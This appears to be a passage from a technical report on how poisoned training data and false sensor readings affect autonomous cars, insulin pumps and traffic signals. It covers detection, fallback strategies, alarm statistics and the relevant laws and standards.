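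More recent measurements use standard image benchmarks, not sensor data. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, splitting the training data into ten parts guaranteed the typical correct prediction against 219 false labels, compared with 173 when the data was split into 1,000 parts. With ten parts, the older calculation could never guarantee a prediction against more than five false labels. The new result covers false labels but not false readings, and it is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

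This reliance on image benchmarks is common. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 115 papers on defending vision systems against poisoning and deceptive inputs, and only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems.

Voting also offers little protection against a shared fault. If a software update makes 60% of the cars misjudge distances, every part of the data will probably contain faulty measurements, even if the data is split by vehicle.

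### Release and rollback

Before releasing a model, engineers can test it on data kept separate from the training pipeline. For a car, the data could come from test vehicles with recently calibrated sensors, driven near obstacles whose positions have been surveyed. For a glucose model, it could come from laboratory blood measurements. A different team should store and label this data, so that no single person can corrupt both sets.

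If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 tests, that limit is about 0.1%. The tests can still miss a backdoor if the test data does not contain its trigger.

A staged rollout adds evidence from real use. The new model first runs in a small part of the fleet, or alongside the old model without controlling anything. If a fault appears on average once every 100,000 kilometres, 300,000 kilometres of driving gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A group of 1,000 cars, each driving 50 kilometres a day, would cover that distance in six days. If the fault appears once every 100 million kilometres, the same cars would need more than 16 years for the same chance of seeing it.

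If a fault appears, the quickest response is to restore an earlier model. To find a safe one, engineers need a list of the records and labels used to train each version. With signed records, engineers can find everything a bad device contributed, delete it and retrain the model.

Retraining is expensive, and in federated learning the server does not have the data. FedTrident instead subtracts an excluded car's past influence:

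repaired model = current model − (sum of the car's updates) / (average number of cars accepted per round)

To remove a bad car's influence from the shared model, the server can add up the car's past updates, divide by the average number of cars it accepted per round, and subtract the result. For example, if the car's updates to one parameter add up to 0.6 and the server accepted 15 cars per round on average, it subtracts 0.04 from that parameter. The server has to store only one running total per car. The repair is approximate because the other cars trained on models that already contained the bad updates, and the error grows the longer the bad car takes part.

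*TrojanTime* (2025) describes a way to repair models that classify sensor signals and other time series. The method isolates the 5% of training samples that activate the network most strongly, then trains the model to unlearn them. The repair was effective when 10% of the samples were poisoned. Rare but genuine events might also activate the network strongly, so the model could unlearn those too.

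Restoring an earlier version works only if that version predates the false data. A stolen key or a bad software update may have a clear date, but slow sensor drift has no clear start, so engineers may have to go back further than seems necessary and lose months of improvements.

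## What a system should do when it cannot trust its sensors

Cleaning the training data protects the next model, but a system that is already running still has to act when it detects a false reading, because a car keeps moving and a patient's glucose keeps changing. An alarm from a residual test or a disagreement between sensors shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't give the true value.

The system has five basic options.

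| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sensor | Other sensors that cover the same area, and knowledge of which one is wrong | Drops the correct sensor, or loses the only view of part of the scene |
| Reconstruct the reading | Enough good readings, and a model of how they normally relate | Produces a normal-looking value in an abnormal situation |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A controller that does not use the suspect sensor | Performs worse, or acts on the same false reading |
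| Hand over to a person | Time, attention and an independent way to check | The person is asleep, distracted or looking at the same false data |
| Stop | A stopped state that stays safe until help arrives | The stop itself causes harm |

Ignoring a sensor is the least disruptive option when another sensor covers the same area. If none does, ignoring it leaves the car with a blind spot. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, describes planners that place imaginary obstacles in the unseen area. This keeps the car from steering into a hidden vehicle, but on a narrow street it may leave the car with no permitted path.

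### Rebuilding readings for a traffic signal

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs traffic readings before an unchanged signal controller acts on them. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. During training, the researchers add noise to recorded traffic data, and the network learns to predict the added noise. In use, the model starts from the corrupted readings and removes the predicted noise in small steps, guided by earlier readings and the last signal phase.

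If some sensors have failed completely, each step combines two sets of values:

state = m × known readings + (1 − m) × generated readings

Here m is 1 for a working sensor and 0 for a missing one, so the model fills in only the gaps. For example, if six cars were waiting on the eastern approach when its sensor failed, and the light there has stayed red since, the model should estimate that at least six are waiting now.

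In simulations based on real traffic data, MDRC cut average travel time by 6.77% under attack and by 12.75% when the sensors for whole directions failed. The second figure is relative to RobustLight, an earlier recovery method, rather than an undefended controller. The first appears to use the same baseline, because the largest gain under attack, 26.18%, matches the difference from RobustLight in that test. MDRC did worse than RobustLight when the researchers moved it to a New York road network with missing sensors.

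The team also connected four roadside radars, a roadside computer, a server and a commercial signal controller at a real intersection. Over 9.16 hours, the system produced 32,319 of 32,388 expected decisions, or 99.79%. This shows that the chain from radar to signal controller was reliable, but not how well MDRC rebuilt readings, because the team timed the model separately. Rebuilding took about 28 milliseconds and the rest of the chain about 10, which together fit well within the one-second control interval.

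MDRC also depends on a separate detector to flag corrupted readings. Li and colleagues assumed this had already happened and applied MDRC directly to corrupted data, so the results don't include the effects of missed attacks or false alarms. A phantom queue that looks like an ordinary rush hour might never trigger the detector, and a model that restores typical traffic might leave the queue in place anyway. Conversely, a real queue after a football match could look like corruption, and the model could smooth it away.

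### When a fixed plan does better

The simplest fallback for a traffic signal is a fixed timing plan, which uses no sensors. The table shows average travel times in seconds for a rule-based controller called Advanced-MaxPressure when half the sensors failed.

| Traffic data | Fixed timing | No recovery | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 1,060 | 610 | 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |
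| Jinan 3 | 383 | 1,110 | 571 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 1,187 | 564 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 783 | 447 | 350 |

Li and colleagues also tested two learned controllers on the same data, for a total of 15 cases. With half the sensors missing, fixed timing beat the undefended controller in all 15 cases and beat MDRC in six. With a quarter missing, MDRC beat fixed timing every time. A city could reasonably rebuild the readings when it loses a few sensors and switch to the fixed plan when it loses many.

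### A simple controller with its own sensor

In vehicles and medical devices, a simple backup controller usually has to do more than follow a timetable. One design, called a simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have proved keeps the system within safe limits under stated assumptions. The complex controller runs the system until the system nears the last point at which the simple controller could take over and still keep it safe.

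For an emergency brake, the switch could happen when the gap to an obstacle shrinks to the car's stopping distance. At 60 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that distance is about 21.5 metres. If a LiDAR measures the gap and an attacker has made it miss a pedestrian, the software measures no gap and never brakes. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the input is false, so the simple controller and the switch both need a source of information that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

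Insulin pumps already have a controller that does not depend on the glucose sensor. An FDA record of a recall of 85 Tandem pumps includes instructions to turn off automated dosing and continue with the pump's preset insulin profile. This protects dosing from false readings, but the profile cannot respond to an unexpected high or low in glucose.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* cites a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed sensors and the steering angle, so a car can still stop this way after losing its cameras, LiDAR and satellite position. It has to work from the last trusted position, however, and small errors grow with distance. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop. If its heading is wrong by one degree, it ends up 0.8 metres to one side, enough to put the wheels of a typical car on the lane marking. If an attacker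 had shifted the estimated position before the alarm, the car would start its blind stop with that error.

### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping is a good fallback for a machine that is harmless at rest, such as a factory robot with nobody near it. It is a poor fallback for an insulin pump, because the patient needs insulin all the time.

Certain Tandem Mobi pumps wrongly detected blockages and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's report of the FDA announcement. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) dates the FDA notice to 25 November and confirms that the agency put the recall in its most serious class. As with the Abbott glucose sensors, the agency links the injuries to the fault but does not establish that it caused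 each one.

Suspending delivery does the patient little further harm if the blockage is real, because the insulin was not getting through anyway, and it stops the software from counting doses that never arrived. If the alarm is false, the suspension causes the loss of insulin that the alarm is supposed to prevent. A user who sleeps through an alarm at one in the morning and wakes at seven has gone six hours without insulin from the pump.

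In an earlier fault in the same product, the fallback was out of proportion to the problem. The Mobi has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user, and the software monitors the motor's electric current. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice of November 2025 explains that some software versions wrongly detected a fault in this motor and shut down the whole pump. This also cut the connection to the glucose monitor, so users lost both their insulin delivery and their glucose readings on the pump. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by then.

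When an insulin pump cannot sound an alarm, adding a second way to alert the user is better than stopping insulin, although there is an argument for stopping because the pump can no longer warn the user of other faults. Another *Insulin Pump Correction* notice covers speaker failures in Tandem's t:slim X2 pumps. The FDA told users of Dexcom sensors to set up glucose alerts on a phone as well, and Tandem planned to add persistent vibration alerts.

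### A stopped car and a fixed signal

An automated car aims for a stopped state called a minimal risk condition, which it reaches through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this state is the least risky one available and not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without assessing the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. By that standard, stopping after the sensors fail would qualify only if the car had chosen a safe path while they still worked.

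*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated cars stopping in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in travel lanes in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car. The reports don't attribute these stops to sensor attacks, but a car that stops after a sensor alarm could block the road in the same way.

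A traffic signal that reverts to fixed timing is much safer than a car that stops in a fast lane. The signal still separates conflicting streams of traffic, drivers know what to do, and the plan can run for days while engineers repair the sensors, although waits are longer. The stopped car is in danger from the first vehicle behind it and remains so until someone moves it. The risk from suspending the pump is between these two, since a brief suspension does little harm but a long one can put the patient in hospital.

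### Two false alarms a week

The choice of fallback matters more because most alarms may be false. A glucose system that checks its sensor every five minutes makes 2,016 checks a week. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the expected number of false alarms is

2,016 × 0.001 ≈ 2 per week

The chance of at least one false alarm in an eight-hour night is about 9%, if the checks are independent. A car that checks its sensors ten times a second with the same false-alarm rate per check would average 36 an hour.

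Suppose the glucose sensor has one real fault a year and the check always catches it. The year also brings about 105 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. Falling back reduces the expected harm only if

p × H > F

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm from acting on a false reading and F is the harm from the fallback. With p at 1 in 106, a false reading has to be more than 106 times as harmful as the fallback. A single alarm could justify switching to the preset insulin profile but would rarely justify stopping insulin altogether.

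If false alarms are independent, waiting for a second alarm raises the chance that the fault is real from below 1% to about 90%. Two false alarms in a row should occur about once in ten years, while a persistent fault would trigger both checks. In practice, false alarms come in clusters. For example, a patient who sleeps on the sensor can distort several readings in a row. The true chance would therefore be lower than 90%.

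The second check delays the glucose system's response by five minutes, which is usually acceptable. A car that checks ten times a second is delayed by only a tenth of a second, during which it travels 1.7 metres at 60 km/h. However, its consecutive readings are even less independent than the glucose system's.

### Setting off the fallback on purpose

An attacker who knows how a system responds to alarms can set one off deliberately. A crude attack that the detector is sure to notice can be enough to stop a car or suspend a pump.

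In the simulated Cologne intersection, switching to the fixed timing plan would have caused longer waits than the attack. The average wait was 15.4 seconds with up to ten phantom cars per lane, but 38.9 seconds under the fixed plan. An attacker who only wanted to cause delay would do better to trigger the alarm and keep the signal on the fixed plan. A better fixed plan would reduce this incentive, as would ignoring sensor data from only the suspect approach and keeping the other three under adaptive control.

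An attacker can also exploit the rule for returning to adaptive control. If the traffic signal returns as soon as the readings look normal, the attacker can make it switch back and forth. If it waits 30 minutes, the attacker can keep it on the fixed plan with a brief burst of false data every half hour, or 48 a day. Having an engineer check the intersection after the second or third alarm would stop this, but would take up the engineer's time.

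Stopping is a worse fallback under attack than after an ordinary fault because one signal can affect many vehicles. A laser beside a busy road could stop one car after another in nearly the same place. The attack would cause less disruption if each car slowed down, increased its distance to the car ahead and continued to a safe place to pull over, provided it had enough trustworthy sensors left to do so.

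### Handing over to a person

A person needs time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. If this takes ten seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres. It must steer and brake itself over that distance without the suspect sensor, so a handover to the driver works only if the car also has one of the other fallbacks. In the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, warnings came late or not at all, and drivers had almost no time to react.

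Remote operators have a harder job than drivers in some respects. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, from sensor faults to flash ice. The operator has to find out which one applies, check that the cause is gone, and decide whether the car should stay put, rejoin the traffic or move slowly to a safer place. This takes reliable live data and a stable radio link, but losing that link is one of the listed reasons for stopping. The operator may also go from a long, monotonous wait to several demanding cases at once. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, based on an analysis of the task rather than measurements of operators.

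The delay gets worse when several cars stop at once, which bad weather, a software fault or an attack on a busy road could cause. If ten cars stop together and one operator needs three minutes for each, the last car waits 27 minutes before the operator looks at it.

People who hear frequent false alarms also learn to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In intensive care, the measured false alarm rate can reach 86%, or about six false alarms for every real one. Two false alarms a week from a glucose system are far fewer, but they may come at night, and the user may start to silence alarms without checking.

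A person can catch a sensor error only with information that doesn't come from the same sensor. A patient can do a finger-prick test, which would have exposed both the high and the low errors in the Abbott sensors. A nurse can feel for a pulse, and a driver can look through the windscreen. Fog and low sun affect the driver's eyes as well as the cameras, but an infrared laser that blinds a LiDAR does not affect the driver's view. A remote operator usually sees the road through the car's own cameras and may see the same false picture as the software.

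Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* sets conditions for relying on the patient, who must be willing and able to test their blood glucose and must see or hear well enough to recognise alarms. The page also warns users not to inject insulin manually while using the pump, because the combined dose could be too high.

Switching from automated to manual dosing can cause an insulin overdose even when the sensor is right. Suppose a user whose glucose is 12 mmol/l distrusts the pump and injects 3 units, the right correction for a target of 6 if one unit lowers glucose by 2. If the automated dosing is still running, it has no record of the injection and can give another 3 units in response to the same reading of 12. The user then gets twice the insulin needed, although each correction was reasonable on its own. To hand over safely, the user has to stop the pump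 before injecting, and the software needs a record of the injection before it starts dosing again.

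## What laws and standards require

Regulators legally require some of these protections. Depending on the sector, a company may have to show that its sensors and networks are secure, that it protects its training data, that it has tested the system with bad inputs, and that it reports and corrects failures. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but many companies follow them because approval authorities accept them as evidence of compliance. Official guidance is usually not binding either.

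### Secure sensors and networks

The main binding rule for vehicles is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A country that applies it approves a new type of car only if the manufacturer has a certified system for managing cybersecurity and has assessed the risks to that type. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a database of vehicle rules, 58 parties applied the regulation in June 2023. The United States does not apply it. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the government's advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

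An annex to the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. They include false satellite-positioning messages, one sender imitating many vehicles, interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of such manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Aiming a laser at a LiDAR arguably also counts as manipulation, although the annex doesn't mention lasers.

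The annex's remedies are poorly suited to such an attack. For a manipulated sensor, it prescribes measures against unauthorised access, but a person can aim a laser at a sensor from the roadside without any such access. Comparing data from different sources would help more, though the annex says only that this "could" reduce the risk. However, if a listed remedy is insufficient, the manufacturer must find another. Regulators at a workshop recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) also concluded that the annex should not become a checklist.

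Manufacturers can base the assessment on ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency considers it a close match for the regulation. Engineers rate the harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, given the time, skill and equipment it takes, then combine the two into a level of risk. These ratings can go out of date quickly, even when the cars haven't changed. For example, the PhantomLiDAR interference attack became much more feasible when researchers found a much cheaper way to carry it out.

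ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity for a vehicle's electronics from design to decommissioning (ISO, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021), but it prescribes no specific technology (SAE International, *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles*, 2021). Krzeszewski expected work on a new edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years (*ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, 2025).

Since March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to include cybersecurity information in new applications to the FDA. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, list the software components, and show reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure. The inclusion of related systems matters for glucose monitors because Bird and colleagues altered the readings in a phone app without tampering with the sensor.

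The EU's NIS2 directive, which each member state implements through its own law, covers infrastructure operators, including electricity and water companies, hospitals and road authorities that control traffic. It requires them to manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. Under its "all-hazards" approach, operators must consider equipment failures as well as intruders, but the directive's articles don't mention spoofed sensors or training data.

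### Protected training data

UN Regulation 155 doesn't mention training data, though some of its rules protect it indirectly. Manufacturers must protect the servers that support vehicles on the road from intruders and dishonest staff, and those servers may store fleet recordings. They must also manage risks from suppliers, which could include a labelling company. The rules are harder to apply to a separate computer cluster that trains models and never communicates with a car.

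Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", against attacks that manipulate the training data. It names both data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Its general rule on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties", but its sentence on data poisoning does not, so that sentence may also cover a labeller with legitimate access.

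Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers accidental errors by requiring training data to be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Training a system on glucose readings from a defective sensor could therefore breach the Act even if no attacker was involved.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a voluntary specification that extends two older safety standards. Under its detailed clauses on data, engineers analyse how errors in a dataset could cause harm, set requirements for the data, check that the dataset meets them, and maintain the dataset over time. The specification also covers retraining a model and approving it again.

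Security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand issued voluntary joint guidance on AI data in May 2025. They recommend that organisations record where data came from, use hashes and signatures to detect changes, and watch for poisoning and gradual drift. An FDA draft from January 2025 also lists data poisoning among the threats that makers of AI-enabled devices should address.

### Where and when Article 15 applies

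Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets different dates for different kinds of system.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in road traffic management or electricity supply | Yes, directly | 2 December 2027 |
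| AI in a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes, though the Commission may limit it | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a car | Not directly; EU vehicle rules have to take its requirements into account | Depends on future vehicle rules |

The limits for medical devices would apply where existing device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. For cars, according to the amendment, vehicle law is expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

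Article 15 may not cover every system in the table's first row. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or is one whose failure endangers people or property. AI meant only to improve efficiency does not meet the first condition. The Cologne traffic controller shortens queues and cannot give conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time, so its operator could argue that it is not a safety component. A regulator could reply that a failure that delays ambulances endangers people.

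The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. It therefore probably excludes an insulin-dosing algorithm like OpenAPS, but could include a learned algorithm that gave the same wrong dose after the same false reading. Medical device law applies to both if a company sells them as medical devices.

A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data is a significant design change, which could matter a great deal to makers who retrain their systems every few months.

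Some networked products can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its other requirements, through another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. A roadside controller that did this would still have to show that it can cope with ordinary faults.

### Tests with bad inputs

Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must test its security measures before approval, and the approval authority must test a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The regulation sets no pass mark, such as a limit on how long an attack may stop a LiDAR from detecting a pedestrian. Authorities must tell each other what minimum performance they require.

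ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Engineers who follow it identify conditions that could make a system behave dangerously, test the system under them, and look for others they have not thought of. It is the vehicle standard most relevant to the Tesla crashes in glare and fog, but it is voluntary.

US rules for glucose monitors that feed automated insulin pumps set numerical accuracy limits. For example, for readings between 70 and 180 mg/dl, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of the blood value. The maker must also provide secure and reliable data transmission. But the accuracy limits apply to readings from a clinical study, so a sensor can meet them and still report false values after a manufacturing fault or an attack.

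For updates to learned software, US law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes to a model before the maker carries them out. FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. If the maker follows the approved plan, it can release the new model without another application.

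Such a plan can speed up the correction of a faulty model, but it can also allow the release of a model trained on corrupted data. Suppose the FDA approves a plan to retrain a glucose-prediction model every three months and release it if its average error stays below 10%. If a defective batch of sensors supplies both the new training data and the test data, the model could learn the sensors' error and still pass. The plan therefore needs to require testing against an independent reference, such as blood measurements.

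Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. The article sets no minimum test score, but developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions. A figure measured only on clean data would reveal little about what happens when a sensor fails.

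Security agencies from several countries published joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in power grids and other industrial systems. They advise operators to test AI before connecting it to live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions, and have a way to continue without the AI. They also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. That would reduce the risk of an intruder reaching the equipment through the AI, but an operator could still act on a false forecast.

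### Reports and corrections

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Results of security monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year |
| NIS2 | Significant incidents | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 hours, final report about a month later |
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | Usually 30 days; five working days in urgent cases |
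| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act's reporting duty doesn't directly apply to cars. For medical devices, it is limited to breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers injuries.

US medical device reporting rules apply when a device may have contributed to harm, whatever the cause, so reports of injuries from Abbott's glucose sensors could accumulate without anyone having to find an attacker. Under UN Regulation 155, by contrast, a manufacturer has to recognise an attack before it can report one. The regulation requires vehicles to record data that investigators can use to analyse attacks, but it doesn't require a LiDAR to save the raw pulses that might reveal a false echo.

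Authorities can also force a correction. A vehicle authority can withdraw its approval, and the FDA can order a recall if a company doesn't act voluntarily. But none of the four reporting rules specifically requires a company to trace whether the false readings were later used to train another model.

Few of these documents name both ways in which a false reading can do harm.

| Document | Binding? | Manipulated sensor input | Manipulated training data |
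|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | Named | Not named |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Left to the manufacturer's threat analysis | Left to the manufacturer's threat analysis |
| ISO 21448 | No | Excluded if it is a cybersecurity threat | Excluded if it is a cybersecurity threat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Covers AI errors; no clause devoted to attacks | Covers dataset safety; no clause devoted to attacks |
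| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from 2027 or 2028, but not directly for cars | Named, as inputs designed to cause mistakes | Named |
| US law on device cybersecurity | Yes | Not named | Not named; in FDA draft guidance only |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Not named | Not named |

### One blinded camera, three assessments

The standard that applies to a sensor failure in a car depends on the cause. If a camera stops detecting pedestrians because a component broke, the failure comes under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. If low sun caused it, it comes under ISO 21448, whose published scope explicitly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and cybersecurity threats. If someone shone a light into the lens, it comes under ISO/SAE 21434. Different teams may assess the three causes, even though the camera produces the same useless image each time.

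The division makes sense because the causes need different expertise, but it becomes dangerous when each team relies on an assumption the other hasn't checked. For example, a security team might accept the risk of LiDAR spoofing because the camera provides a backup, while the safety team treats the two sensors as independent because it leaves attacks to the security team. In the Autoware simulations, the car hit a parked vehicle even though the camera still worked.

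The calculations differ too. If two sensors each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

That matches the strictest target in ISO 26262 for random hardware failures. But the calculation doesn't cover an attacker who can disable both sensors at once whenever a target drives past. For attacks, FDA guidance advises medical device makers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack.

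Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers both kinds of cause, with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction and notes that both can affect a model's inputs or its training data. A company could still assign the paragraphs to different teams and leave the same gap.

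### What a joint analysis involves

Defenders of the current standards can reply that the standards already require safety and cybersecurity teams to work together. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires the two teams to communicate, and ISO/SAE 21434 uses that safety standard's scale to rate injuries from an attack. ISO/TS 5083, a newer specification for automated driving, includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. For industrial systems, the technical report IEC TR 63069 recommends checking that security measures don't interfere with safety functions and that safety functions don't weaken security.

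UN Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to have staff who understand vehicle risk assessment, and gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of relevant knowledge. The European Commission's report on the proposed AI Act, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, says the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system. A company can therefore protect a vulnerable model with independent checks elsewhere in the system, but only if someone assesses the parts together.

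The reply is only partly convincing. A company could satisfy a requirement to communicate by holding regular meetings that change nothing in the design. ISO/PAS 8800, the newest of the four main vehicle documents, has no clause devoted to security, and ISO leaves ISO/SAE 21434 out of its table of related publications. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, which would be an opportunity to add the connection to security.

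A useful joint analysis would start from the false reading and consider every cause. For example, a loose connector, fog or a laser could make a LiDAR miss a nearby pedestrian for one second, long enough to cause a collision at 60 km/h. The safety team would estimate how often faults and weather cause such a gap, and the security team would estimate what an attacker needs to create one. Both teams would then test the same fallback against all three causes, including an attacker who triggers the fallback on purpose.
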